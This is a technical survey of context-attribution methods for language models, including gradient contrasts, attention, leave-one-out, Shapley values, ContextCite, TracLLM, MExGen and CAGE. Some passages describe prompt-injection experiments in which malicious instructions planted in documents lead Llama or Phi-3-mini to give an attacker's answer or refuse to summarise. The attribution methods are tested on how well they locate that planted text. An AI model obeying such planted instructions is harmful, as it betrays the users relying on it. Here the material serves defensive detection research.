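The question "Why did the model write 'elles'?" has many correct answers. The English sentence contains "they", the verb is plural, and French puts a pronoun after "Sont-" in a question. But these would be equally good reasons to write "ils". Asking why the model wrote "elles" rather than "ils" excludes those reasons and leaves the evidence about gender.

Yin and Neubig introduced this kind of question to the study of language models. They call the rejected alternative a foil. In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient method gives the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction, because a verb ending in "-ing" should follow it. The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking". Each foil isolates a different reason for the same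 prediction.

The method subtracts the model's output for the foil from its output for the generated token, and then takes the gradient of the difference:

$$S^*(x_i) = \left\| \nabla_{x_i}\big(z(y) - z(f)\big) \right\|,$$

where $x_i$ is an input token's embedding, $y$ is the generated token, $f$ is the foil and $z$ is the output, for instance the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Yin and Neubig also tried it on a translation model, which had to choose the French for "your" in "You cannot bring your dog here". The ordinary explanation of "votre" marked only English words, and these cannot explain the choice of the formal word. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation also marked "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal words that the model had already written.

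Yin and Neubig then tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw inputs to GPT-2 and guessed which of two words it had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The improvement is small, and it is evidence only that the explanations are useful.

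Yin and Neubig had to supply the foils, whereas PECoRe gets them from the model by recording what the model would have written at the same position without the context. Nobody has to guess in advance which distinction the context affected. Sarti (2026), in *From Insights to Impact*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, calls these foils "ecologically valid counterfactuals".

### Three targets compared

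The target determines whether this produces a real contrast. Let $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ be the probabilities of token $v$ after the same prefix, with and without the context respectively. Let $\nabla_c$ be the gradient with respect to the embedding of a context token $c$.

The first target that Sarti and colleagues tested is the probability difference, $p(y) - q(y)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_c\,[p(y) - q(y)] = \nabla_c\,p(y) - 0 = \nabla_c\,p(y).$$

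The second term vanishes because $c$ is not part of the input that produced $q$, so changing its embedding cannot change $q$. The subtraction affects the scores of the question and the prefix, which are in both inputs, but PECoRe discards those scores. For the context tokens, the probability difference gives exactly the same scores as the ordinary gradient.

Qi and colleagues use a different target in their citation method, MIRAGE. They subtract the probability of the foil $f$, and take both probabilities from the run with the context:

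$$\nabla_c\,[p(y) - p(f)] = \nabla_c\,p(y) - \nabla_c\,p(f).$$

Here both terms depend on $c$. A context token that raises "elles" and "ils" equally gets a score of zero, as it should.

The remaining target is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Since $q$ again does not depend on $c$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_c \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla_c\,p(v) + \sum_v \nabla_c\,p(v).$$

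Probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the last sum vanishes. The remaining sum adds the gradient of each token's probability, weighted by the token's log ratio. With the earlier figures for this position, the weights are 2.08 for "elles", −1.67 for "ils" and −0.69 for the rest. The sum therefore already contrasts "elles" with "ils", and it weights other tokens in proportion to how strongly the context raised or lowered their probabilities.

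The following invented rates show the effect on three context tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each embedding is a single number, so the length of a gradient is its absolute value.

| Context token | Rate for "elles" | Rate for "ils" | Rate for the rest | Score: probability difference | Score: two tokens | Score: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sisters | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
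| phoned | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| father | −0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

"Phoned" makes pronouns in general more likely. Its score is a third of that for "sisters" under the probability difference, about a sixth under KL and zero under the two-token contrast. "Father" pushes the model towards "ils", but it still gets about two thirds of the score for "sisters" under all three targets, because none of them gives the scores a sign.

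The choice of target may matter less in practice than the formulas suggest. If "elles" and "ils" were the only candidates, any gain in probability for one would be an equal loss for the other, so the two-token contrast would double every attribution score without changing the ranking. The foil matters more when there are several other candidates, or when the target uses raw scores, which can all rise together.

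The two-token contrast also fails when the model would write the same token without the context. If a document raises the probability of "Berlin" from 0.90 to 0.99, the foil is also "Berlin", so the difference and the score of every word in the document are zero. In the run on the stolen cow, the model writes "il" with or without the context, so the non-zero scores must have come from another target. KL still works in the "Berlin" example. If we treat all the other tokens as one, its gradient is 2.40 times the gradient of the probability of "Berlin", so it ranks the context tokens as the ordinary gradient would. KL scores are also zero when the context as a whole leaves the distribution unchanged, whereas an ordinary gradient can still be large.

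But KL is computed for a position, regardless of which word the model wrote there. So if the model randomly samples "ils", PECoRe may pair it with "sisters", even though "sisters" made "ils" less likely.

The PECoRe paper does not make clear which contrast its experiments used. Sarti and colleagues describe the probability difference as "conceptually similar" to Yin and Neubig's method, but taken literally, the formula is not similar for the context tokens. Their pseudocode generates the foil, which neither the probability difference nor KL needs. In a remark in the paper's first version, they wrote both tokens' probabilities under the input with context, as Qi and colleagues later did. The corresponding remark in the later version takes the foil's probability from the run without context.

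An appendix to the later version contains no derivation, so it does not settle this. It defines an attribution method as target-dependent if the scores change whenever the target does, and counts gradient methods as target-dependent. Strictly speaking, the probability difference is a counterexample, because it is a different target from the plain probability but gives the context tokens the same scores. The definition is still useful for separating gradients from attention weights, which do not depend on the target at all.

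### Selecting the cues

In their controlled experiments, Sarti and colleagues selected cues with the same rule as in detection. Qi and colleagues instead kept the three highest-scoring context tokens, or the top 5%. For one answer by Zephyr 7B, they plotted the context tokens' scores for the generated token "9". Only a handful of document tokens scored high, so the top 5% was enough to find the document that contained the number.

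These rules will usually select a cue whether or not there is a good one. A top-three rule always selects three tokens, and a top-5% rule selects 100 tokens from a 2,000-token context, however little any of them mattered. The other sample run on the stolen cow, with mBART-50, shows the problem. The context-sensitive token was a curved apostrophe, and four of its five cues are convincing because they are pieces of the preceding French text that contain curved apostrophes. Their scores range from 0.002 to 0.007. The fifth cue is the English word "stable", which also scored 0.002 but has no obvious connection to an apostrophe. The scores are little help in judging the cues, since the threshold rounds to 0.00 and the 1.524 for "cow" came from a different model, with no common scale for comparison.

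### Attention weights

Attention weights are an older source of scores and take less compute. Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers that each contain several attention heads. At every position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions it can draw on, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If a head gives "sisters" a weight of 0.9 when the model is about to write "elles", most of what that head passes on comes from the position of "sisters". The 0.9 could therefore be used as an attribution score for "sisters".

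A model's many attention heads can have very different weights. Sarti and colleagues tried two ways of getting a single score. The first averages over all heads and layers, which can hide a useful signal. If one head out of eight gives "sisters" a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0, the average is about 0.11. The second uses only the head whose weights agree best with human annotations on a given dataset. For the small OpusMT model, the example in the published code uses head 8 of layer 5.

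The best head's score estimates how well attention could do under ideal conditions. Finding that head requires examples in which people have already marked the cues, which new text lacks. A head that works for pronouns may also be useless for verb tenses. When Sarti and colleagues replaced hand-labelled context-sensitive tokens with automatically detected ones, the best-head method lost the most agreement with annotators. Because they chose the head for its plausibility, its agreement with people is not evidence of faithfulness.

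Another limitation of every head is that its attention weights are the same whichever output token we want to explain, because the model calculates them before the output distribution. An attention map for this position would therefore be identical for "elles" and "ils", so we could not use it to explain the choice between them. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into a single score, has the same limitation. A weight shows how much information a head took from a position, but not what the information was or whether later layers used it.

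### Computing cost and access to the model

Qi and colleagues give the cost of the gradient version as

$$2F + nB,$$

where $F$ is the cost of a forward pass (one ordinary run of the model over the text), $B$ is the cost of a backward pass, and $n$ is the number of context-sensitive tokens. The two forward passes score the whole answer with and without the context. Each selected token then needs its own backward pass, because each has its own target. For an answer of 300 tokens with 20 context-sensitive ones, this comes to 2 forward and 20 backward passes. Without detection, tracing every token would take 300 backward passes, so detection also saves computing time.

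The computation required still rises steeply with the size of the model and the length of the context. Qi and colleagues tested no model with more than seven billion parameters. They found that, for models with fewer than ten billion, their method could take about as much computation as checking citations with an eleven-billion-parameter entailment model, or less. For larger models, they suggest methods that need only forward passes, such as attention rollout.

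*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes two other ways to reduce the hardware needed. Inseq can load a model with its parameters rounded to four or eight bits, or spread the calculation over several machines. Rounding changes the model slightly, so the scores describe the rounded version, which is harmless if that version also generated the answer.

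In practice, outsiders can apply these methods only to models whose parameters are public. Gradients and attention weights require access to the parameters and intermediate calculations, which a company's interface doesn't provide if it returns only text and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Qi and colleagues accept this access as a strict requirement and argue that an accurate account of context use is impossible without it.

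### Pairs from unannotated Wikipedia translations

In 2023, Sarti and colleagues ran both steps on text without labels for context-sensitive words or their cues. They used OpusMT Large and mBART-50 to translate Flores-101, a benchmark with groups of three to five consecutive sentences from English Wikipedia. They used KL divergence as both the detection metric and the attribution target, and applied the stricter threshold of two standard deviations to both steps.

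In one case, OpusMT mistakenly used the feminine "elles" for the king and Madam Elizabeth, and PECoRe traced the word to the phrase "mob of market women". Sarti and colleagues conclude that the model had misidentified whom "they" referred to. This is the natural reading, but we would see the same pair if the word "women" had simply made feminine forms more likely, without the model working out who "they" were.

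Changing the context could help decide between the two explanations. If the model still writes "elles" after someone replaces "market women" with "market traders", the cue was probably wrong. If it switches to "ils", the cue mattered, but either explanation could still be right. A better test would keep the word "women" but make the mob male, for example "a mob of men selling women's hats". If the model still writes "elles", a simple association with the word "women" becomes more likely.

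In the second case, an article on a rugby tournament mentions that the games began at 10:00 am and then reports a "26-00 win against Zambia". With the context, mBART-50 translated the score as "26:00", and PECoRe traced this to the clock times in the preceding English and French sentences. A benchmark of pronouns and ambiguous words could not have found this error, which is a good reason to run detection on ordinary text. The model also got the score wrong without the context, writing only "26" and leaving out Zambia's score.

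Several other pairs trace to the model's own earlier mistakes. mBART-50 had translated "reindeer husbandry" in one sentence as the farming of "renards" (foxes). It wrote "renards" again in a later sentence, although it correctly wrote "rennes" without the context. It also translated the tennis term "tie break" as "rupture de cravate" (the breaking of a necktie) because it had done so before. Sarti lists occasional overreliance on earlier translations among the weaknesses that PECoRe exposed. The same tendency can also help. OpusMT Large expanded the abbreviation CEP as "Conseil Européen" (European Council) without context, but with context it used the correct name, "Conseil électoral provisoire", which begins with words from the previous sentence.

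These are selected examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Each pair is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people are good at inventing reasons why one word should have influenced another. Calling the clock time a convincing cue for "26:00" is a judgement of plausibility, based partly on how alike the two look. The gradient adds evidence that the model's probabilities were sensitive to the clock time, but it only measures sensitivity to very small changes in the embedding.

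A missing pair is even harder to interpret. In a separate demonstration, Sarti and colleagues gave Zephyr 7B Beta a text about a fictional church built in 1877 and asked how old it was. The model answered that it was 143 years old and added the date in brackets. PECoRe traced the date to the text, as expected, but paired "143" with an instruction to answer in only a few words rather than with the date. The model almost certainly calculated the age from the date, since 1877 plus 143 is 2020. The date may have scored just below the threshold, or the gradient may not capture the kind of influence it had.

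When no part of the context stands out as a cue for an answer, that can suggest what to test next. In the 2024 Inseq demonstration, Sarti and colleagues gave a small model, StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B, Wikipedia passages and a question about Hawaii. No part of the passages stood out for the answer, although the names of other islands had influenced a remark the model added about their population. This suggested that the model had memorised the answer, so they asked again without the passages. The model answered correctly, which shows that it could have relied on parametric knowledge the first time, though not that it did.

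## Measuring influence by removing parts of the context

Sarti and colleagues tested the context as a whole when they removed the Wikipedia passages and repeated the question about Hawaii. Removal methods test individual parts, usually sentences or passages. They delete a part, keep the original response fixed by forced decoding, and measure how far the response's probability falls. Each measurement takes one forward pass. This directly measures the effect of a large change to the context, which a gradient can only approximate.

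### Leave-one-out and redundancy

The simplest removal method is leave-one-out, which deletes one part at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a part $s_i$ as

$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \log P(y \mid x, C \setminus s_i),$$

where $y$ is the response, $x$ the question, and $C \setminus s_i$ the context without $s_i$. Other authors subtract the probabilities themselves, which makes the arithmetic below easier. A context of $n$ parts needs $n + 1$ forward passes, one with the full context and one without each part.

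Suppose a search system retrieves two passages, A and B, which both state that the capital of Germany is Berlin. The model gives the answer "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 with either passage or both, and 0.1 with neither. Then

$$\text{LOO}(A) = P(\text{A and B}) - P(\text{B only}) = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0,$$

and the score of B is also 0. Going by these scores, neither passage mattered, yet deleting both would cut the probability to 0.1. Parametric knowledge can act as a further copy that no deletion removes, a problem that Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examine in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

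This failure is easy to produce. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in each of 100 long documents from the question-answering dataset MuSiQue. They cut the documents into 100-word passages and tried to find the ones that had made Llama 3.1 8B give the attacker's answer. Only 17% of the passages that leave-one-out picked contained any of the malicious text. When they instead gave the model each passage on its own and measured the probability of the attacker's answer, the figure was 94%.

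Scoring each passage on its own worked well because any one copy of the instruction was enough. It fails when the model has to combine passages. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither text supports the conclusion alone, so both could get low scores. Leave-one-out works here because deleting either text leaves the conclusion unsupported.

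### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, handle both cases. The idea is to add the parts of the context one by one, record how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. For the two passages about Berlin there are only two orders:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
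| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, which is the whole difference that the context made. Shapley values always have this property. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is a set of parts already present, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the response when the context contains only $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. With two passages it is ½ each time, so $\phi_A = ½ \times 0.8 + ½ \times 0 = 0.4$.

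Now suppose the model needs both passages, as in the example about heights, so the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise.

| Score of each passage | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability with that passage alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley value identifies every influential passage here, but it is the same in both columns. A reader who sees 0.4 and 0.4 cannot tell whether the passages are duplicates or two halves of an argument. If that distinction matters, the leave-one-out scores are worth reporting as well.

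The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because twenty passages have over a million subsets and each subset needs a forward pass. Researchers therefore sample a limited number of random orders, which makes the scores noisy. In the MuSiQue test, Shapley values from five random orders reached a precision of 68%, compared with 94% for scoring each passage alone, and took about a hundred times as long (456 seconds per document against 4).

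### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced ContextCite in a 2024 NeurIPS paper of the same name. The method needs far fewer runs because it assumes that the effects of different sentences roughly add up.

1. Split the context into $d$ parts, normally sentences.
2. Draw $n$ random masks. Each mask $v$ is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, where 1 means "keep this sentence" and 0 means "delete it". Every combination is equally likely, so on average half the sentences remain.
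3. For each mask, delete the sentences marked 0 and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response by forced decoding.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. Probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, whereas logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model to the results by choosing the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

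$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

6. Use the weight $w_j$ as the attribution score of sentence $j$.

The last term in step 5 is the lasso penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, the method would need many more masks. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 masks, which is too few to determine 98 weights without assuming that most are zero. Two sentences, both about temperatures, received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06.

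To explain one statement in a longer response, the method uses the probability of that statement given the response so far.

ContextCite also works for the two passages about Berlin. The logit is −2.20 with neither passage and 2.20 with either or both. If we fit the linear model to all four masks without a penalty, each passage gets a weight of 2.20, half of the total difference of 4.39. These scores can be sensible even when the linear model is wrong about every combination. Here it predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, while the actual probabilities are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90.

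The problem gets worse with more copies. If the context contains five copies of a sentence, adding one changes the probability only when the mask has deleted the other four, which happens one time in 16. Each copy's weight is therefore about a sixteenth of the total effect, whereas its Shapley value would be a fifth. Only one mask in 32 deletes all five copies, so a small sample may not include one. This may be why ContextCite's precision was only 72% on the documents with five malicious instructions, even though Wang and colleagues gave it 500 masks.

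#### Experiments and applications

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in probability. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Because leave-one-out tries deleting every sentence, no method can beat it on this measure when one sentence is deleted, and any advantage over it has to come from deleting several.

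The assumption that few sentences matter held fairly well. For 95% of the statements in the summaries, at most 11 sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted individually. On Natural Questions, where the model answers search queries from Wikipedia articles, the corresponding number was 6. Both are leave-one-out counts, so they omit sentences whose information is repeated elsewhere in the context.

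The assumption that effects add up is less secure for short answers than for summaries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare the linear model's predictions with the actual results for 16 randomly chosen examples from each dataset, using 256 masks. The rank correlations range from 0.75 to 0.99 for the news summaries and from 0.37 to 0.96 for Natural Questions.

They also tried three applications:

- **Checking answers.** They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its earlier answer followed from them. Compared with supplying the full context, this improved its ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones by up to 5.0% on HotpotQA and 4.8% on Natural Questions.
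- **Shortening the context.** Answering again from only the highest-scoring sentences raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by up to 3.1% on HotpotQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions. Keeping just one sentence on HotpotQA lowered it by 1.3%.
- **Finding planted instructions.** On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini it did so in 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks and 85% of a small set of computer-optimised ones, so the "more than 95%" in the paper's main text is too generous for that model.

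In one of the misses, someone had planted text in an article about Tupper Lake, a place in New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so the explanation was probably right, although the test counted it as an error.

### Making removal cheaper

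By Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own estimate, explaining a response with ContextCite costs 32 times as much as generating it. Leave-one-out on a long document can cost even more. AttriBoT, from November 2024, speeds up leave-one-out with several shortcuts:

- **Reusing calculations.** A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't affect its calculations for the first 49. Storing these saves about half the work in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
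- **Scoring paragraphs first.** AttriBoT deletes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then deletes individual sentences from those. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** A smaller relative of the original model scores the original response. The sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a model with one billion parameters reached 0.88.
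- **Checking the smaller model's choices.** The large model can rescore only the sentences that the small one ranks highest. The top ten from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sentences that stood out for the large one.

Combining these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast as it is without them, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. Liu and colleagues report that the results are more faithful than those of earlier methods, but they measure faithfulness by agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT therefore misses the influence of redundant text, as leave-one-out does. Scoring paragraphs first only partly helps. If two sentences in one paragraph both state the answer, deleting the paragraph reveals their influence, but deleting either sentence alone still gives a score of zero.

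TracLLM similarly searches from large groups of passages to small ones, and can use Shapley values at each stage. Suppose there are 200 passages and the user wants the five most influential. TracLLM first forms eight groups of 25 passages and scores each group as if it were a single passage. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the ten halves, and repeats this until every remaining group contains one passage. This takes six rounds, with at most ten groups scored per round, so the number of runs grows logarithmically with the number of passages.

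Wang and colleagues also changed the averaging. Passages about Alice and Bob are informative only in orders where the other half of the argument is already present, so averaging over all orders lowers their scores. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest gains, for example the top 20%. In the Berlin example, each passage would get 0.8 instead of 0.4. The scores then add up to twice the actual effect, so they are useful for ranking passages but not for dividing up credit. TracLLM can also combine several methods by taking each passage's highest score.

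On the MuSiQue documents, TracLLM had 94% precision and took about 404 seconds, while ordinary Shapley values had 68% precision in a similar time. Scoring each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in 4 seconds, because these attacks needed only one copy of the instruction. A stronger argument for TracLLM is a proof that covers both columns of the table above. TracLLM with exact Shapley values will find a whole set of passages if any one of them is enough to produce the response, or if the model needs all of them, as long as the user asks for at least that many passages. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases.

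### Single tokens, long inputs and text-only models

When a sentence contains a name, a date and a price, a single score for the sentence doesn't show which of them mattered. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, but it replaces the language model with a much simpler predictor. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the words leading up to that token. To explain a generated token, it compares the question and the response so far with these stored entries. In the paper's experiments, the simple predictor copies the token that follows the closest match. Shapley values then divide the credit for predicting the generated token correctly among the context tokens. The exact values take little computation because entries that match poorly don't affect the prediction.

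These are exact Shapley values for the simple predictor, not for the language model, which is never run with parts of the context removed. The method also relies on exact matches between tokens. If the generated token doesn't appear in the context, as with a paraphrase or the result of a calculation, the method gives no credit to any context token.

TokenShapley does well where answers repeat the source. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which annotators marked the source passage of each short answer, it picked the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, against 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal representations. When Xiao and colleagues instead deleted the highest-scoring sentences from news articles, the log-probability of the summary fell by 1.01, less than the 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 masks. The deletion test is better evidence of what the model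 relied on, but it favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to deletions of this kind.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which keeps the original model and varies the size of the units. It scores sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Users can score the units with leave-one-out, a local version of Shapley values, or a linear model like ContextCite's, fitted to tests that delete only a few units at a time. Staying close to the original text makes each test more realistic. But if a fact appears in more units than the method deletes at once, no test will remove every copy.

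MExGen can also work with models that return only text. It has the model generate a new response from each shortened context, then measures how similar the new response is to the original one, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. This method is less sensitive than using probabilities, which can change even when the text does not. For summaries by DistilBART, a small model, the rank correlation between text-only and probability-based scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the similarity measure.

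Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an earlier way of applying Shapley values to text, by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring the change in the output. At least one version of MExGen did better in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Plain leave-one-out never scored far below the more elaborate versions. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 to rank the parts of its context by their importance to its own summary. MExGen's rankings had a larger effect on the output, scoring 12.7 against 10.5 on one dataset and 14.1 against 13.5 on the other (higher is better).

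The paper's user study illustrates the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought a text-only version explained the model more faithfully, while 35% chose the version based on probabilities. However, the researchers had recommended using probabilities whenever they are available, based on the automated tests.

### Influence that passes through generated text

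Removal methods also use forced decoding, so they too can miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier words. Suppose a user asks how old a hall was in 2020. The model's first sentence restates the date in the document, 1900, its second subtracts that date from 2020, and its third concludes that the hall was 120 years old. If ContextCite explains only the conclusion, the restated date stays in the response no matter what ContextCite deletes from the document. Scoring the whole response would show that the date in the document influenced the response, but not that it influenced the conclusion.

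CAGE (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) traces such indirect influence, normally at the level of sentences. It can use removal, gradients or attention as its base method.

1. Score the influence of every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the response, on each generated sentence.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide the scores for each generated sentence by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
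3. Treat the sentences as points in a graph, with an arrow from each sentence to every later one it influenced, labelled with its share.
4. To find a prompt sentence's total influence on an output sentence, multiply the shares along each path between them and add up the results.

Here are some invented shares for the example about the hall.

| Generated sentence | Date in the document | Question | Restated date | Subtraction |
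|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated date | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Conclusion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The direct share of the document's date in the conclusion is only 0.1, the same as the question's. But the date also reaches the conclusion through the restated date, which contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and through the restated date and then the subtraction, which contributes $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.336$. Its total is therefore about 0.60, and the question's is about 0.40. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, all the totals come from

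$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers paths with one sentence in between, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs from earlier text to later text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. For one dataset, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." into arithmetic problems as distractors, then counted how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the influence. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from this test. With leave-one-out-style removal on Llama 3 8B, for example, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.44. In tests that deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured the output's probability, CAGE did better in every comparison, but the gains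 were smaller, averaging 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on a dataset of multi-step questions and another of factual statements.

The shares in step 2 always add up to 1, so they hide the size of the raw scores, as relative context saliency does. CAGE therefore attributes the whole response to parts of the prompt, even if the model wrote it entirely from parametric knowledge. It can compare the influence of those parts, but a separate test is needed to show that the prompt mattered at all.

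Multiplying shares also assumes that influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. If the model's first sentence had given both the hall's date and its architect, the source of the architect's name would get some credit for the age, even though the model calculated the age from the date alone.

Alternatively, the model can write its reasoning again after each deletion, as in the text-only version of MExGen. If the date is missing, the model cannot copy it into its first sentence, so this method reveals the date's indirect influence without a graph. But the new response may differ for many reasons, and a single similarity score cannot show which ones caused the difference.

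### Replacing a token instead of deleting it

Deleting part of the context can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. If the response then becomes less probable, the cause could be this change in meaning rather than the missing information about New York.

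A method from May 2026 avoids gaps altogether. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the actual prompt with an average over every token that could have stood in the same position. The score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} B(t)\,P(r \mid p_{\mu \to t})},$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_{\mu \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in that position. The weight $B(t)$ is the probability of $t$ given the rest of the prompt, including the words after it. Language models predict only from left to right, so the method uses Bayes' rule to work this out from the probability of $t$ after the preceding words and the probability of the following words after $t$.

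This measures something different from deletion. Suppose the rest of the prompt makes "Berlin" 95% certain in "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the response has a probability of 0.9 with "Berlin" and 0.1 with anything else. The average probability of the response is then $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, and the score is $\ln(0.9/0.86) \approx 0.05$. "Berlin" scores near zero because the surrounding words already imply it, even though replacing it with "Hamburg" would change the answer. A low score therefore means that the token added little information to the rest of the prompt, even if the model relied on it.

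Negative scores can also be useful. For a prompt that began with the label "Passage", the second half of that word received a negative score on Llama-3.2-1B, meaning other tokens would have made the model's rather confused response more likely. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. The evidence is limited, since they tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters on seven short prompts. The exact calculation also requires a lot of computation because it considers the whole vocabulary at every position.

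### Choosing between removal and gradients

In the MuSiQue test, a gradient method took 9 seconds per document, compared with 192 seconds for leave-one-out, but only 6% of the passages the gradient method picked contained malicious text. The method summed gradients over the whole response, without first selecting context-sensitive tokens or contrasting them with a foil. The result is a reason to be cautious about simple gradient scores on long documents, but it doesn't test PECoRe.

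Removal is usually better for finding which of many passages produced an answer, while gradients are usually better for tracing one word to another. Removal also has an advantage when there are many statements to explain. A single forward pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same set of removals can be used for every statement.

| | Removal | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
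| Access needed | The probability of a fixed response, or only generated text for some versions | The model's parameters and intermediate calculations |
| Cost | One forward pass per deletion: $n + 1$ for leave-one-out on $n$ parts, typically 32 to 256 for ContextCite | Two forward passes for detection, then one backward pass per selected token |
| Unit of explanation | Usually sentences or passages; words at greater cost | Single tokens, whose scores can be added up for longer units |
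| Typical error | Leave-one-out gives redundant passages scores near zero; deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text | Small changes may not predict the effect of removing a word; scores based on length do not show whether a word helped or hindered |

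## Checking plausibility against human annotations

Gradient, attention and removal methods all produce a list of generated words and the parts of the context that supposedly influenced them. To test whether such a list is plausible, researchers compare it with text in which people have marked both the words that depend on the context and the cues that determine them. When Sarti and colleagues evaluated PECoRe in 2023, they knew of only one resource with both kinds of annotation, a collection of subtitles called SCAT.

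### The annotated examples

SCAT, which Kayo Yin and colleagues published in 2021, pairs English dialogue with French translations. A program searched for "it" and "they" translated as "il", "elle", "ils" or "elles", and annotators marked the words that showed which pronoun was right. In one example, somebody complains about a song (the feminine "cette chanson"), so the next line, "How does it haunt you?", becomes "Comment peut-elle vous hanter?"

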